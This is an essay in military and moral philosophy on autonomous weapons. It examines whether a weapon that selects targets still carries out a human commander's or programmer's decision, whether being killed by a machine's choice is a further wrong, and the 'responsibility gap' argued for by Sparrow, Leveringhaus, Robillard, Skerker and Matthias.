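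People often decide many cases at once by setting a rule. If an examiner rules that every candidate with fewer than 40 marks fails, she has decided, in an ordinary sense, that a candidate with 35 marks fails, and she can't tell that candidate that nobody decided it just because a computer added up the marks.

But if the man's brother opens the shed door, it doesn't follow that the man decided to shoot his brother. Philosophers call reports of what someone decided, believed or wanted "opaque", because a true report can become false if one description of a person is replaced with another that fits the same person. So premise 3 survives the objection, because no person decided to attack that particular target. Yet the weapon can still be carrying out a human decision when it kills, because someone decided to attack anyone who fitted a description.

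The examiner's rule covers its cases well because the marks are what she cares about. But a commander who orders an attack on any tank in a valley means only enemy tanks that are still fighting and have no crowd of refugees beside them. If the weapon attacks a tank while its crew are climbing out with their hands up, it has followed his rule, but he would have refused to attack that tank if asked. His decision covers the case only in the sense that he accepted the risk of something like it. How much of the killing was his decision therefore depends on how closely the target profile matches his reasons for attacking, and on how often a target in that place is likely to fit the profile but not his reasons.

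A reported attack in Ukraine is an unusually clear example of a decision on a rule. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. He has reason to praise his own drones, but if his account is right, someone decided that everybody in that field should die, much as a gunner does when he shells a field.

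Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents the attack as lethal targeting without human intervention, and argues that laws written for human decisions cannot deal with it. Kokhanovskyy's words suggest almost the opposite, that a human made a very definite decision. That decision is frightening because it allowed no exceptions, so a wounded man in the field would presumably have died as well.

### A sentry, a trap, a dog and a hired killer

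In some older ways of arranging a death without being present, someone clearly makes a new decision between the order and the death. Suppose a captain orders his sentries to shoot anyone who crosses the wire at night, and a sentry sees a figure at the wire and fires. The sentry made his own decision, because he could have held his fire if he had noticed that the figure was a lost child. He was still carrying out the captain's standing order.

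Similarly, a man paid by a woman to kill her husband might take the money and go to the police. If he goes through with the killing, he has decided to do so, but she has still decided that her husband should be killed. Suppose instead that she wants one of three witnesses killed as a warning to the others, and doesn't mind which. She decides that a witness will be killed, and the killer decides that it will be the youngest. If he had thrown a die to choose, nobody would have decided that it should be the youngest, but the death would still have carried out her decision. An autonomous weapon that attacks one of several similar vehicles seems closer to the die than to the killer.

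A booby trap goes off without any new decision. The victim triggers it, and everything it does follows from how someone built it and who comes along.

The dog is harder to classify. A handler lets it loose on three burglars, who run in different directions, and it goes after the slowest. It is natural to say that the dog chose him, since it saw all three and could have gone after another or been distracted. But it couldn't have spared him for being a hungry twelve-year-old with a loaf of bread. A sentry might, and that is the main reason to think the sentry makes a decision he has to answer for. The dog, not the handler, selected the boy, but biting him was roughly what the handler asked it to do.

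A weapon that dives on any radar with a certain signal resembles a flying booby trap. A weapon that weighs many features of a scene and picks one vehicle out of twenty is more like the dog. In both cases, a human may still have made the decision to kill, even though the weapon selected the target. In the same way, the captain made the decision to kill even though a second person decided whether to fire.

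### Who does the killing?

Sparrow makes a stronger version of the argument, in which the robot's own agency comes between the person who launches it and the death. His version depends on a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon than the Pentagon's. The weapon must identify and choose targets without human oversight, and it must be so complex that, even when it is working perfectly, people remain somewhat uncertain which objects or persons it will attack "and why". He wants to exclude automatic systems such as ship-defence guns. His clearest example is a weapon whose behaviour depends largely on machine learning, in which software develops its own way of doing a task from examples.

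Sparrow thinks people would struggle to explain what such a weapon did without adopting what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Chess players do this when they say a program wants to get its queen out early. Nobody can follow the program's millions of calculations, but talking about what it wants predicts its moves well enough.

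This probably does not give the weapon the kind of agency that could displace the launcher's. Uncertainty about the outcome isn't enough, since a person who throws a die doesn't know how it will land. And if the intentional stance is only a convenience for people who cannot follow the calculations, the weapon would be an agent for the infantry who face it but not for an engineer who could trace every step. Dennett, more generously, held that having a belief is little more than behaving in a way the stance reliably predicts. But a chess program would also have beliefs in that sense, and nobody holds it responsible for anything.

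Sparrow concedes much of this. The strongest form of his argument depends on thinking of the robot as doing the killing, which he says "seems problematic" unless engineers build machines that really are moral agents. He accepts that people could equally well think of the robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another, even if who that other person will be is not settled in advance. He thinks at least some of the weapons in development when he wrote would have no agency and would transmit the intentions of whoever commanded their use. His remaining argument depends on the respect that soldiers owe their enemies, and therefore on what sending a robot to kill someone expresses.

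Sparrow points out that the more advocates praise these weapons for making complex decisions without a human operator, the harder it is to believe them when they also say that the weapon is merely a tool. He suggests that a machine might have enough agency, or enough of an imitation of it, to interfere with the "transmission" of intention even though it is not a moral agent. A garbled telephone line interferes with transmission because the listener hears something the speaker did not say. Similarly, a weapon could be said to interfere if it attacks something its commander did not intend, but it is hard to see what has gone wrong if it attacks exactly the kind of vehicle the commander wanted it to attack.

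### The weapon as an executor

*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), by the philosopher Leveringhaus, denies most directly that the weapon decides anything. It argues that autonomous weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers made. On this view, the Harpy applies its programmers' decisions much as a clerk's calculator applies the pass mark an examiner has set.

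The commander's decisions matter as well as the programmer's. A programmer may describe a type of tank in software years before anyone launches the weapon, without knowing where anyone will use it or against whom. The commander chooses to launch it over a particular valley on a particular night, but may not know how the software distinguishes a tank from a tractor. Neither of them alone decides to attack tanks in that valley on that night. The view that the weapon carries out a human decision is more plausible if the decision belongs to both of them, but then their parts of it can fail to match, for instance if the programmer assumed an empty desert and the commander launches over farmland.

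Leveringhaus thinks the weapons only carry out human decisions, but he also thinks it morally bad that they replace human agency in warfare with artificial agency. These claims are consistent if a soldier who carries out someone else's decision still has agency because he can refuse. The sentry at the wire carries out the captain's decision, but he might see the child and not shoot. If a gun that fires by itself replaces him, there is one fewer person who could stop the captain's decision from being carried out, even if the gun decides nothing.

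The philosopher MacIntosh (2014) argues in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* that deploying a robot is not very different from sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol. In each case someone delegates a task to an agent he does not then directly control, and people have long applied law and morality to such arrangements. MacIntosh also treats autonomous weapons as fire-and-forget weapons, and responds to critics who want a human being to make a judgment at the last moment, as a state governor may take a final telephone call before an execution.

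MacIntosh replies that it is often wrong, and sometimes impossible, to reconsider at the last moment. Nobody can call back a bullet just before it hits, so a rule that required this would forbid guns. An enemy may be able to hack a missile that its owner can recall by radio. A commander may also have good reason to think that he will judge better beforehand than in the confusion of battle. In that case he does well to make a plan and keep to it, even if he expects to be tempted to change his mind. MacIntosh makes the strong assumption that this commander has morally good aims, uses the best information available, and chooses whatever has the best expected results.

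He accepts that new facts can change the answer. If it turns out that many more people will die than the commander predicted, the commander ought to reconsider and may have to abort the attack. This weakens the comparison with a rifle bullet, which reaches its target in about a second, because a road can fill with refugees in two hours. The comparison shows that a killing does not become wrong merely because nobody could stop it at the end. It doesn't show that a commander may give up the power to recall a weapon for two hours. Whether he may do so depends on what he gains by it and on what is likely to change in that time.

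MacIntosh also considers whether a person might learn something about morality itself at the last moment. A soldier who has decided that an enemy must die may see him and realize that any killing is worse than he had thought. Someone who launches a machine instead cannot make that discovery in time to prevent the death. MacIntosh answers that some people already know the horror of killing, and that others could learn about it afterwards by visiting the site or talking to the victims' relatives. Those others would learn too late to save the first victim, but MacIntosh accepts this when the attack does enough good.

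Most of these arguments are about keeping to a decision, so they apply only if someone has made one. A man who has resolved to kill a certain general can keep his resolve or abandon it, but a commander who has launched a weapon at any general in the province has not resolved to kill the particular one it strikes. He can cite his earlier resolve against the demand that he reconsider at the last minute, but not against the complaint that nobody ever considered whether to kill that particular man.

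MacIntosh's grenade example comes closer to answering that complaint. A few people in a room are all equally liable to attack, and someone must stop them to save many others. One attacker throws in a grenade, which kills some, maims some and leaves others almost unhurt. Another moves around the room at superhuman speed, pushing shrapnel into people's bodies by hand and choosing who gets enough to die and who only enough to be crippled. The injuries are the same, but the second attack seems much worse. MacIntosh concludes that killing can be less bad when it is more random and requires only one questionable decision. He adds that the judgment reverses if the people differ, so if one is known to be a psychopath and another is unlikely to harm anyone again, the attacker should choose between them.

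This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a human decision about each victim always improves a killing. It gives less support to autonomous weapons, because they attack whatever matches a profile rather than selecting at random. A closer parallel would be an attacker who moves around the room and injures only the people wearing helmets. Whether that is better or worse than the grenade depends on how well helmets indicate who is dangerous.

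In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) is willing to speak of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions, but she denies that such a decision is always morally flawed simply because a weapon made it. She examines four arguments that it is, finds none of them convincing, and gives a further argument for developing the technology. She hopes that dropping this worry will let people focus more on the issues about these weapons that she thinks are important. If Burri is right, someone who accepts all five steps of the argument for a difference in kind still needs another argument to show that the difference makes the killing worse.

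### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Robillard thinks that the whole debate rests on an incoherent picture of the weapon. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, objects that critics imagine something that makes genuine decisions and yet isn't responsible for them. His alternative is that an autonomous weapon is either a social institution in physical form or a genuine agent. He restated the argument eight years later. As Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

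1. An autonomous weapon either is an actual agent that makes decisions, or it is not.
2. If it is, then it is responsible for its targeting decisions, and it also has rights, or at least interests that people ought to take into account.
3. If it is not, then responsibility falls back on the people who designed, deployed and used it.
4. These two possibilities are the only ones.
5. So there is no responsibility gap.

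Robillard is sure that no program will ever be conscious or make real decisions. He thinks a weapon's apparent decision is really the "collective intentionality" of its programmers, meaning what they jointly set out to do, built into a physical object. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he says it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures exists as software or as an office building full of workers. He admits that the weapon may do something none of the individuals intended, but says this happens in every large collective undertaking.

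A small example shows he is right about that. Three officers must decide whether to approve an attack, and their rule is to approve it only if a majority thinks the target is military and a majority thinks the expected civilian harm is acceptable.

| Officer | Is it a military target? | Is the civilian harm acceptable? | Would this officer attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
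| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule sends the aircraft because each of the two conditions has a majority, even though two of the three officers oppose the attack. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The attack is still a human decision, and the officers can't disown it by pointing out that most of them opposed it.

However, all three of these officers considered this particular target, whereas the programmers of an autonomous weapon did not. In an ordinary office, somebody reads each file and can take an odd one to the manager. If software replaces the staff, nobody reads the files. Robillard could answer that some offices divide the work so finely that no clerk sees a whole case, yet people still say the office decided it. That answer is fair, but people complain about such offices for much the same reason that they complain about autonomous weapons.

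The best reply to the dilemma is that something can select among options without being a moral agent. Robillard conflates two meanings of "agent". If an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses between actions, a dog is an agent and premise 2 is false, because the dog is not responsible for biting the boy. If an agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, premise 2 is true, but the second half of the dilemma then groups rocks and rifles with dogs, toddlers and perhaps some weapons. It is not obvious that these all leave responsibility with other people in the same way. Premise 3 may still be right, as it usually is for dog owners, but it needs a separate argument. Child soldiers pose a similar problem because they clearly make decisions but may not be fully responsible for them.

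Robillard would call this talk of "quasi-agents", which he thinks discourages programmers and officers from examining their own part in a death. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that nothing falls between a tool and a person, and animals plainly do. He also wrote in 2017 that if a weapon had some additional autonomy, it would bear responsibility in proportion to how much it had. That wording leaves room for cases between being an agent and not being one.

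He also accepts that some accidents could not have been foreseen and that nobody is responsible for them. He regards them as no different from any unforeseeable equipment failure. The dilemma therefore shows less than its conclusion suggests. If it works, it shows that a weapon's autonomy creates no special kind of death for which nobody is responsible, but it leaves open how many deaths will count as accidents.

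### Criteria that nobody wrote down

The view that a weapon only carries out a human decision is easiest to believe when engineers wrote down what the weapon should look for. Someone must have specified, for example, which radar emissions the receiver on the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile checked for. With machine learning, engineers instead collect thousands of pictures, label each one "tank" or "not a tank", and let a training program adjust a very large set of numbers until the software's answers mostly agree with the labels. The software may be excellent at recognising tanks, but nobody chose the features it uses, and even the engineers may be unable to say what they are.

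Suppose an engineer writes a rule that identifies a mobile rocket launcher as a heavy vehicle with a long object raised at an angle from its back. He forgets about fire engines, and a weapon using his rule destroys one with its ladder up. The engineer made a mistake, but he did decide on a rule that covers the fire engine, and a colleague who read it might have noticed the mistake. Now suppose a second weapon was trained to recognise launchers from photographs, most of which showed the launcher with its rockets raised, and it destroys the same fire engine for what turns out to be the same reason. Nobody decided on the second weapon's rule. The engineers decided that the weapon should attack rocket launchers, and that its software had done well enough in tests for someone to rely on it.

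So learned recognition weakens the executor view, but mainly when the weapon makes a mistake. When the second weapon destroys a launcher, it has done what people decided it should do. It hardly matters that they can't explain how it recognised the launcher, since most people can't explain how they recognise a face either. But when it destroys the fire engine, it follows a criterion that no person ever considered, so Leveringhaus can describe that attack as the execution of a programmer's targeting decision only by using the phrase very loosely.

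Tests can partly make up for not knowing how the software recognises a target, but a test result from one place may mean little in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank. In a valley with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, it will pick out on average 9.5 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about one attack in a hundred will be a mistake. Near a motorway with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will pick out on average 5 civilian vehicles, and about one attack in three will be a mistake. The commander gives the same order in both places, to attack tanks. A hand-written rule with the same error rates would produce as many mistakes, but its engineers could read it and warn the commander which civilian vehicles were at risk.

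Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and says that many weapons with AI are "black boxes" that can adapt in real time. But software can be a black box without adapting. Engineers can train it, test it, and then freeze it, and it may be just as hard to understand as before. If the software kept learning after launch, the weapon doing the killing would differ from the one that was tested, and the executor view would be at its weakest.

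A reader who commented on Robillard's 2017 article raised a similar difficulty. People first program the weapon to learn, then program it to fire according to how the scene relates to what it has learned. In the reader's view, neither step alone produces the attack, and the connection between the people and the outcome becomes very weak. Robillard had already allowed that something about learning algorithms might make a weapon's decisions truly its own, which would make the weapon a genuine agent. But a weapon isn't an agent just because nobody wrote its criteria. Nobody wrote the criteria that a modern spam filter uses, and that doesn't make the filter an agent. Likewise, neither a person nor an agent inside the machine chose the criterion in the fire engine case. But people did decide to train the software on those photographs, to accept its test results, and to launch the weapon where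 there might be fire engines.

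## Whether being killed by a machine's choice is a further wrong

Suppose two enemy lieutenants die. A cruise missile kills the first in a headquarters that an officer picked out from photographs. A loitering munition kills the second in a command vehicle that matched the weapon's target profile, though nobody on the attacking side knew the vehicle existed. Both men were lawful targets, no civilians were nearby, and the same commander accepts responsibility for both deaths. If autonomous weapons are objectionable only because they make mistakes or leave nobody to blame, the second lieutenant has no more grounds for complaint than the first.

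Many people feel that being killed by a machine's choice is a further wrong, and they often explain it in terms of dignity. The ICRC's Gisel, for example, objected that autonomous weapons reduce human beings to data. Scharre has called this "an unusual, almost bizarre critique", because soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who quotes him in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the objection concerns what people owe one another as persons, even when they are enemies, and not how horrible the death is. That is a fair answer, but it still has to be explained what a commander who uses such a weapon owed the person it killed and failed to give him.

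### Killing as a relation between persons

In "War and Massacre" (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why some acts are wrong in war even when they would save lives. He held that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a subject, and must "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Killing can meet this requirement, as when a soldier shoots an enemy rifleman because the man is fighting. Bombing a town so that its grieving inhabitants will press for surrender does not meet it, because the bomber is using them to influence their government.

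Sparrow builds an argument against autonomous weapons on this requirement:

1. Someone who kills in war must stand in a relation of respect to the person killed, which includes recognising what makes him a legitimate target.
2. Only a person can stand in that relation.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, no person stands in that relation to him.
4. So the killing wrongs him, however accurate the weapon is.

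Sparrow himself doubts the third premise, since the commander may be the one who kills. The officer who launched the cruise missile may have respected the first lieutenant enough by recognising that anyone working in the headquarters was directing enemy troops. If so, the commander can respect the second lieutenant by recognising the same about anyone riding in such a vehicle. If this general recognition is not enough, both lieutenants have a complaint, as does almost everyone killed by shellfire. Either way, the argument does not separate the two weapons. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, also call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

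Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suspect that Sparrow has misread Nagel. On their reading, the reason the victim is a target matters most. An attacker respects a man by attacking him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and fails to respect him by attacking him for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area. This reading seems closer to Nagel's concerns. A weapon that looks for tanks could meet Nagel's requirement, but neither a weapon nor a human sniper instructed to look for any adult man in a certain valley could. The requirement is therefore a useful test for target profiles, whether a person or a machine applies them.

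### What people take respect to require

Sparrow also argues that what counts as respect depends partly on custom, and this argument works even if the weapon is only the commander's means of killing. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, and custom partly settles what counts as mutilation, but it is still a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill a man treats him like vermin, and he cites a 2013 American survey that found strong hostility to the idea.

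Sparrow's comparison with corpses helps him answer an obvious objection. Pfaff remarks that an Islamic State fighter wouldn't know whether a human or a machine process led to the bomb that struck him, so the difference hardly seems to matter. But a dead soldier doesn't know what anyone does to his body either. Others object that a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether it comes from a crewed helicopter or a robot. Sparrow answers that the officer is launching a robot that carries a Hellfire, and the robot is the means of killing that people find contemptuous.

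This argument does not count against cruise missiles, because few people think of them in this way. It therefore distinguishes the two weapons, but the distinction depends on public attitudes and could shift. Sparrow accepts that his argument would no longer hold if people grew used to autonomous weapons, as they grew used to artillery and submarines. The newsletter *AI Ethics Says Slow Down* reports that Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in 2026 and found that they were uneasy mainly about fully autonomous lethal force, rather than military AI in general. That is roughly what Sparrow would expect. But people may be uneasy because they think such weapons will kill children by mistake, rather than because they think the weapons disrespect lawful targets. A better survey would describe the two lieutenants and ask whether the second had been treated with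 more contempt than the first.

### Does a more accurate weapon show more respect?

Jenkins and Purves also argue that respect can be a reason to use autonomous weapons. Suppose it would be permissible to send soldiers into a town, but an autonomous weapon would probably kill fewer civilians. They think sending the weapon is then consistent with what people ordinarily mean by respect.

Sparrow replied in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016). According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks it is a mistake to look only at the civilians spared, because some weapons are evil in themselves. Sparrow accepts that such weapons can sometimes discriminate, since even anti-personnel mines can defend an installation inside a marked and fenced area. He also does not rule out that using them could be justified. In his more careful formulation, using such a weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".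 He and his critics might therefore agree about what to do in an emergency and still disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. Skerker and colleagues answer that poison gas, napalm and the other weapons usually called evil in themselves are cruel to the people they hit, and that autonomous weapons need not be.

Pfaff tries to show more exactly how accuracy could amount to respect, using a principle from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum. The principle holds that people who follow a policy can be said to act for someone's sake if the policy sometimes benefits him and never disadvantages him. A weapon that lowered every civilian's risk would meet this condition, but one that only lowered the total number of deaths might not, because it could raise the risk to some civilians.

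Suppose an attack by soldiers would expose each of a town's 1,000 civilians to a 1 in 100 chance of death. Suppose also that an autonomous weapon would reduce the risk to 1 in 500 for 900 of them, but would raise it to 1 in 25 for the 100 who travel in farm lorries, because it tends to mistake these for military ones. Using the weapon would reduce the expected number of deaths from 10 to 5.8 (1.8 + 4), but the people in the lorries would be four times as likely to die. Nobody could truthfully tell them that the commander chose the weapon for their sake, and he would have to defend his choice by the lives it saved overall.

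None of this benefits the second lieutenant, who was a lawful target whichever weapon was used against him. At most, it shows that a wrong done to him might be worth accepting to protect civilians.

### Moral judgment and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that better engineering would not remove. As *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they thought that earlier critics had relied too much on the shortcomings of existing technology. One of their two arguments is about judgment:

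1. Deciding rightly whom to kill requires moral judgment.
2. No list of rules, however long, can capture moral judgment.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So no machine has the judgment that these decisions require.

Trying to write such a list makes the second premise easy to believe. An engineer might start with "attack enemy tanks". But some towns put old tanks in playgrounds for children to climb on, an example Sparrow gives, so the engineer adds an exception for playgrounds. The enemy could then protect a working tank by parking it in a playground. A sensible officer would deal with each case as it came up, without having thought of it beforehand.

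The third premise has held up less well, because engineers now train much of their software on examples instead of writing out a list of rules. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, the chairman of a 2014 commission on drones recalls its conclusion that, with the machine learning of the time, nobody could program ground weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He now asks whether people can train AI systems to apply moral constraints. Jenkins and Purves had already changed their position by 2016. They wrote that recent successes, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had made worries about machine "understanding" moot, since machines could outperform people without it. But it is much harder to train or test a machine to judge whether twelve civilian deaths are too many for destroying a bridge, because no fixed rule settles that question the way one settles who has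 won a game of Go.

Even if the argument about judgment succeeds, it does not obviously distinguish autonomous weapons from cruise missiles. A cruise missile cannot make moral judgments, so the planner makes them before launch. A commander can do the same for an autonomous weapon when choosing the area, the time limit and the target profile. In both cases, those judgments may no longer fit if the situation changes after launch. This is more likely during a long search than a short flight, but the difference is one of degree.

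The other argument in the 2015 paper applies even to a weapon that always picks the targets a good soldier would pick:

1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill someone should be able to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Autonomous weapons decide whom to kill.
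5. So there is something wrong with their killing, even when they kill the right people.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who enlists because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, though he kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind the rules. Most people would be uneasy if a government deliberately filled its army with either, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. Purves and colleagues treat this as a strong but not absolute reason against autonomous weapons, and accept that a much lower error rate could outweigh it.

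Human beings compare less favourably with weapons when we consider how real soldiers behave. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a study of US troops in Iraq by the Army's medical command and calls the number of war crimes the troops admitted or had seen "staggering". A weapon cannot kill from hatred or revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that something incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. That conclusion is slightly hasty, because if having no reasons is better than having vicious ones but worse than having good ones, the choice depends on how common each sort of soldier is and how much a soldier's motives matter compared with what he does.

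A more serious difficulty is that the commander who launched the loitering munition may have had excellent reasons. Nobody expects a bullet to have the right reasons, because the person who fires it can have them. The argument therefore works only if the weapon decides in a sense that takes the decision away from the commander. But according to the third premise, the weapon has no beliefs or desires, and something with neither seems to decide only as a tossed coin does.

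The 2015 paper concedes that if engineers gave a mine sensors to tell soldiers from civilians, the improved mine would face an objection that the old one escapes, because only the improved one would choose whom to kill. The paper would weigh that objection against the lives saved. But it is hard to see why a soldier who steps on the improved mine has an extra grievance because it would have spared a child. If he does, the argument supports a difference in kind between autonomous weapons and cruise missiles, with cruise missiles on the acceptable side. On this objection alone, old-fashioned landmines would also be acceptable, and few opponents of autonomous weapons would want to draw the line there.

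### Rights that soldiers give up only to one another

Skerker and colleagues look for the wrong in the victim's rights rather than the killer's motives. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill one another without wronging one another, which philosophers call the moral equality of combatants. They explain it as a kind of tacit bargain in which a soldier, by taking on the role, gives up his right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who keep to the rules and gains permission to target them. An ordinary civilian who shot him would normally still violate that right, because he has not given it up to everyone.

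The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A soldier can target an enemy without wronging him only because the enemy has given up, to him, the right not to be targeted.
2. People can give up this right only to a being that can bear duties.
3. Autonomous weapons cannot bear duties.
4. A soldier may not pass on his permission to something that could not have received it.
5. When an autonomous weapon attacks an enemy soldier, the weapon targets him, and the person who launched it does not.
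6. So the attack violates the enemy soldier's right.

The third premise assumes that a being can have duties only if it understands moral rules as more than the rules of a game and appreciates the value of human life. Skerker and colleagues think that people learn this value from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine might follow every law of war without any such understanding. They illustrate the fourth premise with everyday parallels. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

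The fifth premise separates autonomous weapons from cruise missiles. When someone fires a gun, they write, "the soldier, not the gun, targets the combatant". Likewise, an officer who launches a missile from a submarine may never see his victims, but he makes the targeting decision that his victims have permitted him to make, and he can feel its weight. So the lieutenant killed by the missile has no grievance. The lieutenant killed by the autonomous weapon has a grievance against the commander, who exposed him to targeting by a machine when he had never given up his right against it. If the argument works, the difference is one of kind, and it would remain even if the public stopped objecting to autonomous weapons.

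The authors raise the main objection to their own argument. If a weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is merely a means, and the person using it does the targeting. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it may be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it. The authors answer the second half by separating moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. A soldier who mistakes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake, and one who reacts a moment too late makes a practical one. A machine could outperform soldiers by making fewer mistakes of these two kinds, without being a moral agent.

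That is plausible, but they grant the first half of the objection, which greatly weakens their position. A Harpy cannot follow the moral rules of war by itself, so by their own account the person who launches it does the targeting, just as with a cruise missile. Their distinction therefore separates all such weapons from some much more capable future machine.

Even for the loitering munition, Skerker and colleagues have not shown that the weapon takes over the targeting. Suppose engineers improve its camera so that it no longer confuses ambulances with command vehicles. It would be strange if the commander therefore stopped targeting anyone. Skerker and colleagues say that the agency of such weapons has an "intermediate status", too slight for the weapon to have duties but enough that the commander no longer counts as the one who targets. Robillard would deny that anything in a weapon has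 this status. They reply to his 2017 article that soldiers make their bargain with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an elderly engineer could be a fair target because of an aircraft he worked on thirty years before. They are right about the engineer, but the commander does use the weapon, so he is a party to the bargain.

The argument also depends on the moral equality of combatants, which many philosophers reject because they think soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no right to kill those resisting them. Skerker and colleagues don't try to win that dispute. They mainly want to explain why so many people are averse to being killed by a robot. One of the three admits that he does not find it worse than being killed by a terrorist.

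### Someone who could have held his fire

Leveringhaus's argument does not require the weapon to decide anything. It depends on the value of something that disappears when a weapon replaces a soldier:

1. A soldier who may kill an enemy is often also free not to.
2. It is valuable that someone in a position to kill can refrain, out of pity or for some other reason, even if he seldom does.
3. An autonomous weapon that has found a matching target cannot refrain, unless someone has programmed it to hold back in just such a case.
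4. So something of value is lost when the weapon takes the soldier's place.

George Orwell described such a moment from the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to snipe at the enemy trenches when a half-dressed man ran along the parapet, holding up his trousers. Orwell did not fire. He said this was partly because he was a poor shot and was thinking about getting back safely, but also because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. No rule of war protected the man, and no engineer would have thought to program such a rule into a weapon. Pfaff argues more generally that people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. He draws a comparison with a machine that sentences defendants. It might weigh more evidence than a judge could, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place.

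The obvious objection is that a soldier who is free to show mercy is also free to shoot a prisoner. MacIntosh looks forward to robots as "unbiased engines of legal purpose", which would at least treat everyone alike. Leveringhaus could reply that a weapon that followed the rules perfectly would not shoot prisoners, because the rules forbid it, but would not show mercy either, because mercy goes beyond what the rules require. Even so, the enemy would be safer facing such weapons than facing soldiers who murdered more often than they spared.

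It is also doubtful that the second lieutenant is wronged, in the sense of having a right violated. Nobody in a battle has a right to pity, so Orwell would not have wronged the man with the trousers by shooting him. The lieutenant loses a chance of pity, and that can still be a reasonable complaint. A condemned man has no right to a pardon, but he would have good grounds to object if the government abolished the office that could grant one.

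The first lieutenant can make much the same complaint. Once the cruise missile was in the air, nobody could see him run out of the headquarters half dressed, and unless someone could redirect the missile, nobody could have spared him. He had a slightly better chance of being spared than the second lieutenant, because the officer could have chosen not to attack that headquarters, while the commander never considered the second lieutenant's vehicle. His chance would have been better still if the missile had circled while someone studied a picture of the target, as the later Tomahawk did in its test. Leveringhaus's argument therefore supports a difference of degree, which depends on how late a person can still call off the attack and how much that person can see. An operator who watches through the loitering munition's camera and can abort its dive preserves much of what Leveringhaus values,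 although the Pentagon would still class the weapon as autonomous.

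## The argument that nobody is responsible

Both lieutenants had a commander who was ready to answer for their deaths. It would be more worrying if an autonomous weapon killed people who should have been spared and nobody could fairly be blamed. The phrase "responsibility gap" seems to come from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which discusses lifts, toys and space vehicles and mentions weapons only in passing.

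### Machines that go on learning

Matthias starts from the control condition, which for him includes knowing the relevant facts. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer hands control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do in normal use. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

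Matthias describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible and that society as a whole bears the cost. He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself, choosing its route from stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. If it drives into a hole, the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars.

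Better programming would not always remove the problem. Lifts in some tall buildings learn by trial and error, so that they can adapt when, for example, a week-long conference fills one floor. This kind of learning inevitably involves errors, and one day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

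Matthias thinks that programmers lose control gradually as their methods change. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it, but one who trains software on examples can only test it from outside. If the software goes on learning in use, those tests go out of date. In genetic programming, programs compete and the software combines parts of the successful ones into new programs, so the engineer may never know the code. Matthias concludes that society cannot do without learning machines and cannot justly blame people for everything these machines do, so it must find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

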